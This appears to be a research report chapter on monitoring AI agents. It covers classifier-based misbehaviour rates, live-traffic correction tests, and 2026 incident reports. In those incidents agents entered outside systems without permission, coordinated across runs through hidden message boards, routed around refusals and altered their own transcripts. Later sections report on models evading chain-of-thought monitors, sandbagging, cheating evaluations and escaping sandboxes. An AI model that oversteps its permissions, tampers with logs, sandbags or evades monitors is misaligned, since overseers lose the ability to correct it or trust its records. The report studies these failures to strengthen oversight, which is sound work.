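The researchers read hundreds of trajectories that developers had marked with "Dislike" to work out what had gone wrong. From these they defined several kinds of misbehaviour, and gave a language model examples of each so it could recognise them. They then ran these classifiers on 10% of daily traffic, about 8,000 trajectories, and on a random sample of about 42,900 trajectories from five consecutive weeks. They also compared two models in a separate analysis.

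| Misbehaviour | Five-week sample | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not follow instructions | 16.0% | 18.7% | 13.2% |
| Made changes nobody requested | 6.6% | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Got stuck in a loop | 5.2% | 2.2% | 3.6% |
| Repeatedly failed to use a tool | 14.0% | 11.0% | 11.1% |
| At least one of these | 29.2% | not given | not given |

The classifiers behind these figures make mistakes. Nanda and colleagues required a precision of at least 80%, so at least four in five flags should be correct. The classifiers raised 17,893 flags on 12,499 trajectories. Even if a fifth of those flags were wrong, and each wrong flag was the only one on its trajectory, about 8,900 trajectories (21% of the sample) would still have had a real problem. The researchers give no corresponding figure for missed cases, so the true rate could also be well above 29%.

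The list of misbehaviours came from complaints, so it can also miss those that developers don't notice. A developer will probably notice an agent that loops or ignores instructions, but not one that quietly reads a file it doesn't need. Nanda and colleagues checked how common their categories were outside the disliked trajectories, but they built classifiers only for those categories.

In the table, Opus 4.5 appears to have followed instructions better than Sonnet 4.5 but got stuck in loops more often, and both differences are statistically significant. But if developers chose the models themselves, they may have given Opus harder tasks, which may cause more loops. The five-week loop rate is higher than the rate for either model, so the five-week sample must include other models or come from a different period.

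### Testing corrections on live traffic

The paper's system, Wink, checks the agent's trajectory every few steps. If it finds misbehaviour, it adds advice to the agent's input without showing the advice to the developer.

A judge concluded that the agent recovered in 90.9% of 5,194 trajectories with one piece of advice, and in 79.1% of 5,360 with several. These rates are hard to interpret on their own because some agents would have recovered without the advice. Nanda and colleagues noticed that the advice sometimes arrived after the agent had already corrected itself.

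They therefore also split live traffic in half for 15 days and switched Wink on in only one half. The share of tool calls that failed was 5.29% without Wink and 5.07% with it. Engineers also had to step in 4.2% fewer times per session with Wink. These averages include the many sessions in which Wink gave no advice, so the effect on troubled sessions was probably larger. The averages are still a better guide to Wink's overall benefit than the recovery rate.

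In a separate test, Wink found misbehaviour in 18.6% of its checks when it only monitored, compared with 15.1% when it also gave advice. The researchers report a p-value of about 0.00003, but they treated the roughly 8,000 checks as independent even though they came from only 1,470 trajectories. If the correlation between checks of the same trajectory were 0.3, the p-value would be about 0.007. The difference would probably still be significant, but the evidence for it would be much weaker.

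Anthropic reports that when its own employees used Claude Code, the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled from August to December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Claude judged both the difficulty and the success of the tasks, and the tasks may have changed over those months, so the cause of the trend is unclear from these figures alone.

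Cost often determines how much a developer monitors. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, Anthropic's classifiers for outputs that break its policies once added 23% to computing costs. The company cut this to about 1% by running a cheap check on all traffic and reserving the expensive analysis for what the check flagged. The check works like a trigger, so nobody closely examines the traffic it doesn't flag.

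### Downloads as a sign of use

Researchers without access to company logs can still study the tools that developers publish for agents. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected 177,436 public tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, all using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the most common open standard for connecting agents to tools. Stein sorted them automatically into perception tools, which read data; reasoning tools, which analyse it; and action tools, which change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending money.

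Over those 16 months, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of total use. Srikumar and Nguyen cite this as the share of tools that agents use to act directly. But Stein measured use by downloads and could not see whether an agent ever called a downloaded tool. The download data also cover only 3,854 MCP servers, the packages in which developers publish tools. These servers contain 42,498 tools, about eleven each, so a download doesn't show which tools the user wanted.

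The category describes what a tool allows an agent to do, whether or not the agent does it. Most of the rise came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer, and an agent can use such a tool just to read a page. The rise is therefore good evidence that developers are giving agents more power to act, but weaker evidence that agents are acting more often.

This also explains how 65% of tool use can involve action tools when Anthropic found only 0.8% of calls to be irreversible. Editing a file counts as an action, but someone can usually undo it. The 65% figure is also based on downloads, while Anthropic's is based on calls.

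The same applies to the share of programming, which was nearly half of the calls in Anthropic's sample, but 67% of the tools that Stein collected and 90% of server downloads. Programmers both publish and download packages more than other people do, so public repositories probably exaggerate their share. Studies of public repositories also miss private tools, such as the more than a thousand internal MCP tools that Meta's developers have, according to Nanda and colleagues.

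Stein's method is more useful as an early warning. An unofficial Google Calendar tool appeared in the data in December 2024, four months before Anthropic offered a ready-made one. In a trial with UK financial authorities, Stein also tracked tools for financial transactions. A regulator could use such data to decide which kinds of agent to look at more closely, then ask the companies that run them for actual records.

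### Checking labels that researchers may not read

Privacy rules can prevent researchers from checking whether a model's labels are right. In both of its studies, Anthropic used software that has a model read the conversations and shows researchers only summaries. For the API calls, the software clustered similar actions and removed every cluster with too few calls or customers.

This protects individual customers, but Anthropic acknowledges that activity limited to a few customers will not appear in the results. If the purchasing agent split orders at only three companies, the pattern might never show up, however often it happened there.

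The researchers could not read customers' API calls to verify Claude's labels, so they checked the labels against internal data where possible. In those checks, Claude's "no human involved" labels were nearly always correct. The labels may be less accurate for customers' agents, which differ from internal ones, because a model's labelling errors can vary between populations.

Researchers can also check a model's labels against automatic records, without reading any conversations. In its follow-up study, Anthropic compared the labels with records of whether each session had added or deleted lines of code. More than 90% of the sessions that the model had labelled as creating or modifying code showed such changes. This is little evidence about the accuracy of the labels for expertise or success, which have no equally simple record to compare them with. The researchers also could not see whether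 anyone later used the code.

An organisation that runs its own agent can read much more, as Meta did, but it also takes on the privacy problem. *Soei* (2026), a paper on monitoring coding agents, reports 1,326 records containing secrets of the kind that might give a reader access to other systems. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that exhaustive logs can collect more data about workers and users than an investigation needs and still not show who had the authority to act.

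Customers could check a provider's labels without the provider reading their data. A customer could draw 300 of its runs at random, compare the provider's labels with its own auditors' verdicts, and return only the numbers of correct and incorrect labels among good and bad runs. However, bad runs are so rare that the sample would probably include none. The provider would learn how often it labels good runs as bad, but probably nothing about how often it misses bad ones.

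## Incident reports: what monitoring missed and how late

A random sample of a few hundred runs will seldom contain a serious failure, so most public knowledge of serious failures comes from incident reports. Many appeared in 2026, when several AI companies found that their agents had entered outside systems without permission, usually during tests. This section focuses on who noticed the intrusions, which records they used, and how long it took, rather than on how the agents broke in.

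### Event, detection and disclosure

The *detection delay* is the time between an event and when someone notices it. Disclosure can come much later, so the disclosure date is only the latest possible detection date.

| Incident in 2026 | Happened | Noticed | By whom | From which record | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's internal agent exposed company and user data | March | Two hours later | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
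| Anthropic's models entered three organisations' systems | From April | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July |
| OpenAI's agents left each other messages during training | From 12 May | 26 May | An OpenAI team | Unknown | 5 August |
| An OpenAI agent entered Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | 11 August | OpenAI | Unknown (found while investigating misaligned activity) | 23 September |
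| OpenAI's agents entered a New South Wales government site | June | 29 September | OpenAI | Old activity records | 2 October |
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 16 July | Hugging Face | Unknown | 16 July |
| OpenAI linked that attack to its agents | 11–13 July | 20 July | OpenAI | Stolen credentials in stored files | 21 July |
| OpenAI's agents used a German wiki | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | By 7 September |
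| A Google Gemini model left its test environment | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | By 3 October |

Anthropic's row shows why the disclosure date is a poor substitute for the detection date. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) reported that the misconfigured tests dated back to April. The delay could be anywhere from close to zero, if Anthropic noticed at once, up to four months, if it noticed just before its announcement on 30 July. The evidence on Google is weaker still, because *AI Agents Broke Boundaries, Costing OpenAI $500K Daily* (Cross, 2026) is a short news article that gives no date for the incident.

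Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident only after Reuters had written about it, and did not say when it had found out. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about the incident for weeks.

The Medicare case has the most complete dates, reported in TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. OpenAI took 54 days to notice what its agent had done. It took another 30 days to email a public mailbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach 13 days later. Better monitoring could have shortened only the first of these delays. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that OpenAI apologised on 29 September for not informing the government sooner.

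An average of the known delays would underestimate the true average, because the incidents that take longest to notice are the most likely to be missing from the table. Statisticians call this right truncation. Suppose ten incidents happen in June, and companies notice five after one month and the other five after six. In October, only the first five are known, so the average delay seems to be one month when it is really three and a half.

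### Alerts that nobody connected

OpenAI's monitoring picked up signs of trouble long before its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack grew out of ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit security flaws. The agents ran in sandboxes that were supposed to isolate them from the internet and from each other, but they could all reach Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI describes four signals:

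- On 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised inside Artifactory. It also saw agents reaching the internet against the rules.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about a port sweep, a systematic probing of network connections. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found the message board in use. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.
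- On 5 July, after heavy agent traffic had put Artifactory out of service, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. They rebuilt the service, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.
- On 19 July, a security tool raised an alert about unusual requests involving identities and permissions.

The attack on Hugging Face was over by 19 July, and the alert concerned separate activity on OpenAI's own systems. While investigating it, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside service. They asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI learned it was responsible. Three days earlier, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer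 to ask whether the break-in affected its data.

OpenAI recognised the attack 9 days after its agents first ran a command on Hugging Face's servers, but 55 days after its staff first saw agents using the message board. For most of those 55 days, OpenAI did not lack alerts, but it writes that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or what the communication between agents meant.

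The account of these missed signals comes from OpenAI. Two organisations that study AI risks, METR and Redwood Research, also sent investigators, who published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They worked at OpenAI for six days and took no payment, although OpenAI supplied the computing credits. Their agreement with the company covered the agents' behaviour during the attack and excluded the earlier incidents in training, the effectiveness of the safeguards and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.

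### Harmless steps in a harmful order

The message board began with actions that the agents had permission to take. OpenAI had given them shared credentials for fetching software from Artifactory. On 12 May, an agent that could not find a file it needed used those credentials to save a note asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. A monitor that checks one action at a time would record only an authorised user saving a small file. The pattern is visible only when someone connects the failed search, the note, and another run that later reads it.

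The Medicare agent's task was to summarise public data on medical spending. When the portal refused some of its requests, the agent found a way around the restriction. Chetan Arora, a software engineering academic at Monash University, told The Indian Express that a monitoring system should treat it as a red flag when an agent is refused and then tries another route. The refused-access trigger for the purchasing agent is based on the same pattern.

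The difference between the two kinds of monitor is easy to write down. If $a_t$ is the agent's action at step $t$, a per-action monitor calculates a suspicion score $f(a_t)$, while a sequence monitor calculates

$$f(a_1,a_2,\dots,a_t).$$

Only a sequence monitor can detect a split order, because each part is within the spending limit.

According to The Indian Express, METR has described a per-action monitor in which one AI system reviews another's proposed action before it happens. If the action looks harmful, the monitor pauses the test for a person to decide. METR found that a harmful action may still get through because it falls outside the monitor's criteria, never reaches the monitor, or is missed by it, or because the human reviewer wrongly approves it.

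OpenAI says its monitors now examine an agent's reasoning, its tool actions and "sequences of activity". The company had previously concentrated on monitoring its internal coding agents. In its August report, it describes extending this monitoring to the training and testing of its most capable models, with the goal of covering every workload in which a model has tools.

Sequence monitoring is limited in practice because the steps that matter may be far apart. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' transcripts were millions of tokens long, and judges tend to make more mistakes on long trajectories. A sequence monitor therefore has to carry forward a short list of facts, such as which requests a system refused, which credentials the agent found and where it saved files. It cannot connect a later action to anything left off the list. Arora warns that slow, persistent attempts are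 particularly easy to miss, since no single step is dramatic enough to raise an alarm.

OpenAI also changed what happens after an alert. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. On 27 June, responders had already found the message board, but the run continued because the staff on call saw no need to stop it. The new pause rule could therefore matter as much as the better detection.

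OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In preliminary experiments on a set of runs from the attack, its automatic reviewer, which checks tool calls that need special permission, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what the attack looked like when it ran the tests. It also reports no false-alarm rate, so the results don't show how well the monitoring distinguishes attacks from ordinary activity.

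### Coordination across runs

ExploitGym launched tens of thousands of agents in July. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them used the message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. This time the agents wrote their messages as directory names, so a conversation looked like a long list of requests to create directories.

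The agents divided the work. One found exposed Hugging Face credentials and posted them. The same agent later found a way to make Hugging Face's servers reveal internal data. Another agent reproduced the method, and hundreds more joined in. While it was active, one long-running agent gave out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that originated with it.

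Some runs make sense only in the context of the group. Several agents volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own tasks, because the results would help other agents cheat the test's scoring system. A reviewer who read one of these runs without the group's messages might conclude that the agent had crashed its environment by mistake.

Wijk and colleagues report that agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical, and OpenAI's automatic reviewer flagged dangerous actions in single runs. Arora's claim to The Indian Express that none of the agents looked suspicious individually is therefore too strong. However, a reviewer could not see from one run how many agents took part, who was directing them, or why some had sacrificed their own tasks.

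Group-level monitoring needs a log organised by the things that runs share as well as by run. The purchasing company could do this in three steps:

1. For every file, mailbox, account and supplier, record which runs wrote to it, read from it or ordered from it, and when.
2. Flag any case in which one run reads something that another run wrote, unless the company set up that exchange.
3. Apply limits to the group's total, for example by adding up all orders for one item from one supplier on the same day.

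If one agent orders five seals and leaves a note asking a colleague's agent to order five more, each run respects the limit. The second step would find the note, and the third would find that the combined order exceeds the limit. In a sandbox where runs are supposed to be isolated, even one exchange between them is worth investigating. In the company's live systems, agents may share supplier files all day for good reasons, so flagging every exchange would raise many false alarms.

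Such a log covers only the places someone thought to watch. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages sent through Artifactory, but agents also passed files through outside services. Fortune (2026) reported in September that independent researchers had found public traces of agent activity: nearly 30 edits on a teacher's chemistry wiki and more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites. They also found tens of thousands of requests to a single news address on a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University. When agents from different companies interact, each company may have a record of only half the exchange.

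### Records that agents had altered

The investigators also had to work out how far to trust the transcripts, because agents had developed a way to make the log show one command while they ran another. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (7%). All of these were small tests that were easy to spot, but the investigators could not rule out subtler cases.

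OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs that its graders or monitors see, but the outside investigators found altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. OpenAI doesn't say in its report whether its monitors read a different set of logs, which could explain the discrepancy. Arora told The Indian Express that about one in five agents had tried to tamper with their records. This misstates the investigators' finding, which was that at least 20% had expressed clear interest in doing so.

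Other gaps had ordinary causes. Container resets had erased parts of many transcripts, and individual actions had no timestamps, so the investigators had to estimate when each one happened. To estimate how much was missing, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that produced each one. They concluded that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Any company with two overlapping records can make the same check. The purchasing company could draw 100 supplier invoices at random and see how many have a matching order in the agent's log.

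### Tests on real systems, under unwritten rules

The Medicare breach happened during an internal test of a model's capabilities, and the attack on Hugging Face happened during a test of hacking skills. The incidents at Anthropic and Google also began as tests, and Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during a test at the UK AI Security Institute. An observer who monitored only live use, assuming that tests have no real consequences, would have missed all of these incidents.

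Test runs may need closer watching than live ones. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber activity to measure what the models could do. Many tasks were also impossible. In ExploitGym, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model despite many attempts, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as a solved one to be discussed there. A company with few reviewers could start with runs in which the agent has failed repeatedly and is still working.

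A monitor also needs a rule to check actions against. Arora calls the limit of what an agent may do its "delegated-autonomy boundary", and argues that many organisations never write it down. An agent may then gain tools and permissions one at a time until it is doing far more than anyone approved. The Medicare agent's task concerned public data, but the files on a public website that are meant to be public are not always obvious. OpenAI says it sometimes notifies an organisation even when it remains unclear whether files were meant to be public.

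The agents in ExploitGym had written instructions to use only one specified vulnerability, and they discussed at length how to get around this rule. The staff lacked a rule of their own, and OpenAI is now defining which behaviours require escalation, including unauthorised coordination between runs, and who may stop a test. Fortune reports that the company also blamed the lack of an industry standard for disclosing such incidents.

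### The cost of searching old logs

In a retrospective log review, investigators search stored records for behaviour that nobody was looking for at the time. OpenAI's review covers 50 petabytes of records. The company is working back month by month to find cases in which models accessed and changed websites or used passwords and other credentials. AI systems do much of the searching.

OpenAI said in a blog post that the review costs more than 500,000 US dollars a day. The *Guardian* reported the post on 3 October. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026) and The Indian Express and Kitson (2026), in *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars*, give the same figure, but these reports all repeat OpenAI's claim and are not independent checks. At that rate, a month would cost about 15 million dollars. The total is unknown because nobody knows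 how long the review will take, and OpenAI plans to use more computing power as it refines the process.

By early August, OpenAI had used 3 million hours of processor time on the Hugging Face investigation and scanned more than 7 billion logs. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing was worth between 4 and 15 million dollars. The outside investigators used about 400,000 dollars in computing credits over six days. That is at most about 300 dollars per transcript, since they also analysed the message board.

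Despite the money spent, the investigation's findings were not completely certain. Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of the material, and they caught it making errors and adopting the point of view of the agents it was reading about. Some of the agents in the attack had been running on the same model. The investigators could not rule out that it had misled them, though they noticed no case of lying.

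Storing fewer records would make searches cheaper, but a company could lose the evidence it needs to find an incident. If OpenAI had deleted its June records in August, it might never have found the New South Wales breach. A company can instead save money by keeping a compact index of refused requests, credentials used and outside addresses contacted, separate from the full transcripts. It could then search the index first and open only the transcripts that match.

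### Why incidents cannot give rates

Incident reports rarely give the number of runs that showed a behaviour or the total number of runs, so readers can't use them to calculate how common the behaviour is. The New South Wales breach happened in June but was missing from every count until 29 September. OpenAI expects to find more cases, so a rise in known incidents may only mean that its reviewers have searched another month of records.

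The published counts also use different units. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations, but one run may affect several organisations, and hundreds of runs may affect the same one. The company also says that a notification does not mean an agent got into the organisation's systems.

Even the detailed records of the Hugging Face attack do not yield a useful rate. The number of agents running is given only as "tens of thousands", so the 700 attackers could have been 3.5% of 20,000 or 0.8% of 90,000. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main part of the attack joined in, but that is no better as a general rate, because agents usually found the board while looking for a way to cheat on an impossible task. The 700 attackers also read the same messages and encouraged each other, so they were not independent cases and in some respects amount to a single event.

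Neither percentage would apply to customers' agents. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the model's tendency to compromise outside infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the wrapper and instructions of OpenAI's commercial products.

Two separate searches can sometimes provide an estimate of how many incidents remain undiscovered. If one search finds $n_1$ incidents, another finds $n_2$, and $m$ appear in both, the estimated total is

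$$\hat N=\frac{n_1n_2}{m}.$$

Capture–recapture, a method biologists use to count animals, can estimate the total number of incidents from the overlap between two searches. If OpenAI's log review found 60 incidents and outside researchers found 20, with 12 in common, the estimated total would be 100, leaving 32 undiscovered. The calculation assumes that incidents found by one search are no more likely than the rest to be found by the second. In practice, an agent that makes thousands of requests to a public website is easy for both searches to find, while one that reads a single file may escape both. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

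## Reasoning text, actions and internals: how much can still be seen

The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack knew that agents had recognised it as unethical because the agents said so in their reasoning text. The investigators could not have learned this from the commands, which showed only what the agents did. Developers also use reasoning text to catch misbehaviour as it happens. In 2026, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that a new model was harder to monitor than its predecessors, so it matters what observers can still learn from an agent's actions and internal state.

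### One deleted file

Suppose the purchasing agent places two orders for seals and then deletes a spreadsheet from a shared folder. It may have been removing a duplicate or evidence of a split order.

The action log shows which file the agent deleted, when, and whether the deletion succeeded. This is sometimes enough. For example, if the spreadsheet was the only copy of the approval records, the company has to respond whatever the agent's reason for deleting it. But the log entry looks the same whether the agent was tidying up or concealing something. Jordan Taylor of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes action-only monitoring, which ignores the agent's reasoning, as a floor that works for tasks where harmful actions are obviously incriminating.

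The agent's *chain of thought*, the text it writes before it answers or acts, may give a reason for what it does. "This duplicates the final order sheet" and "the manager might notice this" point to very different explanations. The text can also reveal a plan before the agent carries it out, which gives a monitor time to stop it. However, the model does some of its computation without writing it down, and a harmless reason in the text may be incomplete. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue.

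Sometimes there is hardly any reasoning to read. AISI put five leading models through 475 cybersecurity test runs each, and every model cheated in some of them. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that some models wrote almost no reasoning for the step the monitor flagged. Asking the models afterwards helped little, because they identified what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. AISI checked its monitor against cheating that people had found by hand, but the monitor may still have missed some cases, so AISI treats its counts as lower bounds.

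Developers can also use a probe like those Srivastava analysed, which reads the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. If $h$ is the list of activations at the moment the agent deletes the file, a simple linear probe calculates

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}} .$$

Researchers choose the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that $p$ is close to 1 for labelled examples of concealment and close to 0 for labelled examples of ordinary tidying. The probe can give a warning even if the agent writes nothing about its reasons. But it learns whatever distinguishes the two sets of examples. If a manager appears in all the concealment examples and in none of the others, the probe may detect managers instead of concealment. Even a good probe shows only that the activations contain information about concealment, not that the model used this information when it deleted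 the file.

Probes may also work less well on a new model. *Rogue AI agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes AISI research in which probes for deception performed well at first but got worse on larger models and harder tasks. Using a probe also requires access to the model's activations, which for most commercial models only the developer has.

For this file, the auditor may do better to restore it from a backup and check whether it was a duplicate. A company can do this only if it keeps backups that the agent cannot delete.

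### What 25 experts expected

In *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues examined how observers might lose these sources of evidence. They interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, government, non-profits and universities, reviewed the literature and added their own analysis. For each source, they asked which properties of current systems observers rely on, how those properties could disappear, and what might preserve them. They found more than twenty ways oversight could degrade.

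One example is memory. Agents now mostly store their notes as text, which let Cloos and colleagues trace an agent's building habits to a few lines in its files. Future agents may store memories as lists of numbers, or developers may let the model's weights keep changing between sessions. An auditor would then have no notes to read or delete. Another example is evaluation awareness, which already threatens the validity of some alignment audits.

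The researchers rated the severity of each problem from low to extremely high. "Extremely high" means that the problem would substantially compromise a source of evidence and leave no clear fallback. They rated likelihood on a standard scale, where "likely" means a 55–75% chance. Each likelihood is the chance that the problem reaches the stated severity before AI systems fully automate AI research and development, so it is not a forecast for a particular year and does not cover systems far more capable than people.

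No single problem is certain to occur, but the researchers conclude that oversight is likely to degrade unless someone intervenes. The combined risk depends on how closely the problems are related. If twenty problems each had an independent 10% chance of occurring, the chance of at least one would be 88%. If they all had the same cause and could only occur together, it would be 10%. Several of the problems in the report share causes, such as more capable models and larger training runs, so the real risk probably falls between these two cases.

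The experts disagreed on some of the most important questions. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes four of them:

- Will developers replace reasoning in text with architectures that reason entirely in the model's internal state? This would remove one of the strongest sources of evidence.
- Can developers prevent harm by watching actions and blocking or reversing the suspicious ones, or do they also need strong evidence before release that the model is aligned?
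- Do "honeypots", controlled scenarios meant to bring out misaligned behaviour, show how a model would act elsewhere?
- If developers train a model to be honest about its reasoning, will it also be honest outside training?

Interviews like these can show that well-informed people find a mechanism plausible and which disputes an experiment might settle, but not how often agents conceal anything or when a source of evidence will fail. The 25 experts were not a random sample and have probably read many of the same papers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 25 independent observations. The researchers also assigned the likelihood ratings using their own judgement rather than by polling the experts.

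The experts worry more about future systems than current ones. AISI says existing techniques "largely work well" for today's systems. Taylor's personal verdict is "Not great, not terrible", because observers can usually catch a model that deliberately does something bad but have much more trouble when the model itself is unaware of the problem.

### Measurements seven months later

AISI has since tracked some of these properties in its tests of unreleased models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2 December 2026) that many of them are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. They call an agent monitorable to the extent that someone can catch it doing something undesirable. The figures below come from a Chinese news account of the report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

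| What AISI asked the model to do | Recent models | Earlier models |
|---|---|---|
| Solve mathematics problems without writing out any working | GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes | At most about 6 minutes |
| Leave specified content out of its reasoning text | More successful, but they had difficulty keeping it up over tens of thousands of words | Less successful |
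| Escape from the weakest simulated sandbox without alerting an action-only monitor | Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded in 45% of attempts, and a model code-named DERWENT in 32% | Below 15% |

The mathematics test matters because a model that can solve a problem without writing anything down may leave no reasoning for a monitor to read. The 40 minutes are an estimate of how difficult the problems are for a person, not of how long the model took. Planning a theft or a cover-up also differs from solving a competition problem, so the result doesn't mean that Astra can do any task that takes a person 40 minutes without written reasoning.

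A separate study, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, used a wider range of tasks and put the figure at probably 15–40 minutes. Astra solved so many of the tasks that the estimate is uncertain, and the researchers were more confident in a broader range of 8 minutes to an hour. The same team had correctly predicted that the figure would rise but underestimated how fast. Using data up to April 2026, it had predicted that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

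The 45% for Mythos 5.2 leaves out the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. Over all runs, the share of undetected escapes was therefore about $0.36\times0.45=16\%$. The 45% is the better measure of what a willing model can do, while the 16% describes the whole test. Neither estimates the risk in ordinary use, because AISI told the model to escape and tested an unreleased version with its safeguards switched off.

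This also explains an apparent contradiction with Anthropic's own results. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the company found the new model had a lower tendency to escape from sandboxes in controlled tests. The results are compatible because Anthropic was reporting propensity while AISI measured capability, and a model can be better at escaping but less inclined to try.

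The monitor still caught nearly every escape that required the most complex series of actions, and AISI still considers monitoring worthwhile, especially where misbehaviour is hard to conceal or requires long reasoning. 凤凰网 also reports that the researchers see no sign that the trends will reverse on their own.

### Less visible reasoning in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had reported similar changes three months earlier, in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the methods at length. OpenAI gave monitors different views of the same runs. One saw the chain of thought but not the actions, another saw the actions but not the chain of thought, and a "full-context" monitor saw both. OpenAI then measured each monitor's recall (called sensitivity earlier in this report), which is the share of misbehaviour it caught.

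Some tests were adversarial, meaning OpenAI gave Astra a reason or an instruction to evade the monitor. The table groups the findings by what Astra had been told.

| What the model knew or was told | Finding |
|---|---|
| Nothing about evading a monitor | Astra's chain of thought contained less evidence of misbehaviour than those of earlier models, partly because Astra wrote less |
| That a monitor would read its reasoning | Astra wrote disproportionately less when misbehaving, and occasionally evaded the monitor that saw only reasoning |
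| To follow a rule about what its reasoning may contain | For reasoning of similar length, GPT-5.5 Thinking succeeded in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9% |
| To evade a monitor that sees only reasoning | Recall fell below 11%, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| To do an unrelated mathematics task unnoticed | A full-context monitor looking for such tasks always detected it |

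The recall figures for evasion, which come from the news site Forkast, show what Astra can do when instructed to evade monitoring, not how often it tries. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* also notes that the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which the company told the model to evade monitoring. For a company that only wants to watch its agent, the decline in the ordinary tests is in some ways more important, because nobody had asked Astra to hide anything in those tests.

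Adding the actions did not fully make up for the missing reasoning. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card's finding of "significantly lower full-context monitorability" than for GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI researcher, says monitors with access to both reasoning and actions still work reliably. Both can be true if recall started high and has fallen only partway.

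OpenAI is less confident about detecting "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs badly on a test. Astra could do this undetected when told to, and OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging. Monitoring actions helps little, because a deliberate wrong answer looks like a mistake. Mowshowitz suggests checking whether the model fails on tasks it should manage, judging by its other results.

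A fall in recall also makes it harder to tell whether behaviour has improved. OpenAI reports that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. But if an old and a new model each break a rule in 1% of runs, and recall falls from 90% for the old model to 45% for the new one, the observed rate falls from 0.9% to 0.45%, ignoring false alarms. The new model then seems to break the rule half as often, although its behaviour is no better. Mowshowitz argues that some of OpenAI's evidence for Astra's alignment has this weakness because it relies on the model's reasoning. He accepts that the decline in monitorability does not undermine results based on Astra's actions.

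The reason monitorability fell so much is unclear. OpenAI attributes the drop to a jump in the model's intelligence, and denies that it came from training the model to make its reasoning look good or from a change in architecture. Mowshowitz thinks the jump in intelligence explains only part of the drop, which is larger than earlier trends suggest. He points out that Astra uses a small amount of "recurrent depth", a technique that lets a model do more of its thinking internally, and that Astra's training data may include many descriptions of how companies monitor reasoning.

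Developers could undo a harmful training choice, but if capability alone is responsible, every company's models will become harder to monitor as they improve. The December results cover models from several companies, which fits OpenAI's explanation, but those companies may have made similar training choices. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects monitoring to keep getting harder.

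### Why reasoning text is still worth reading

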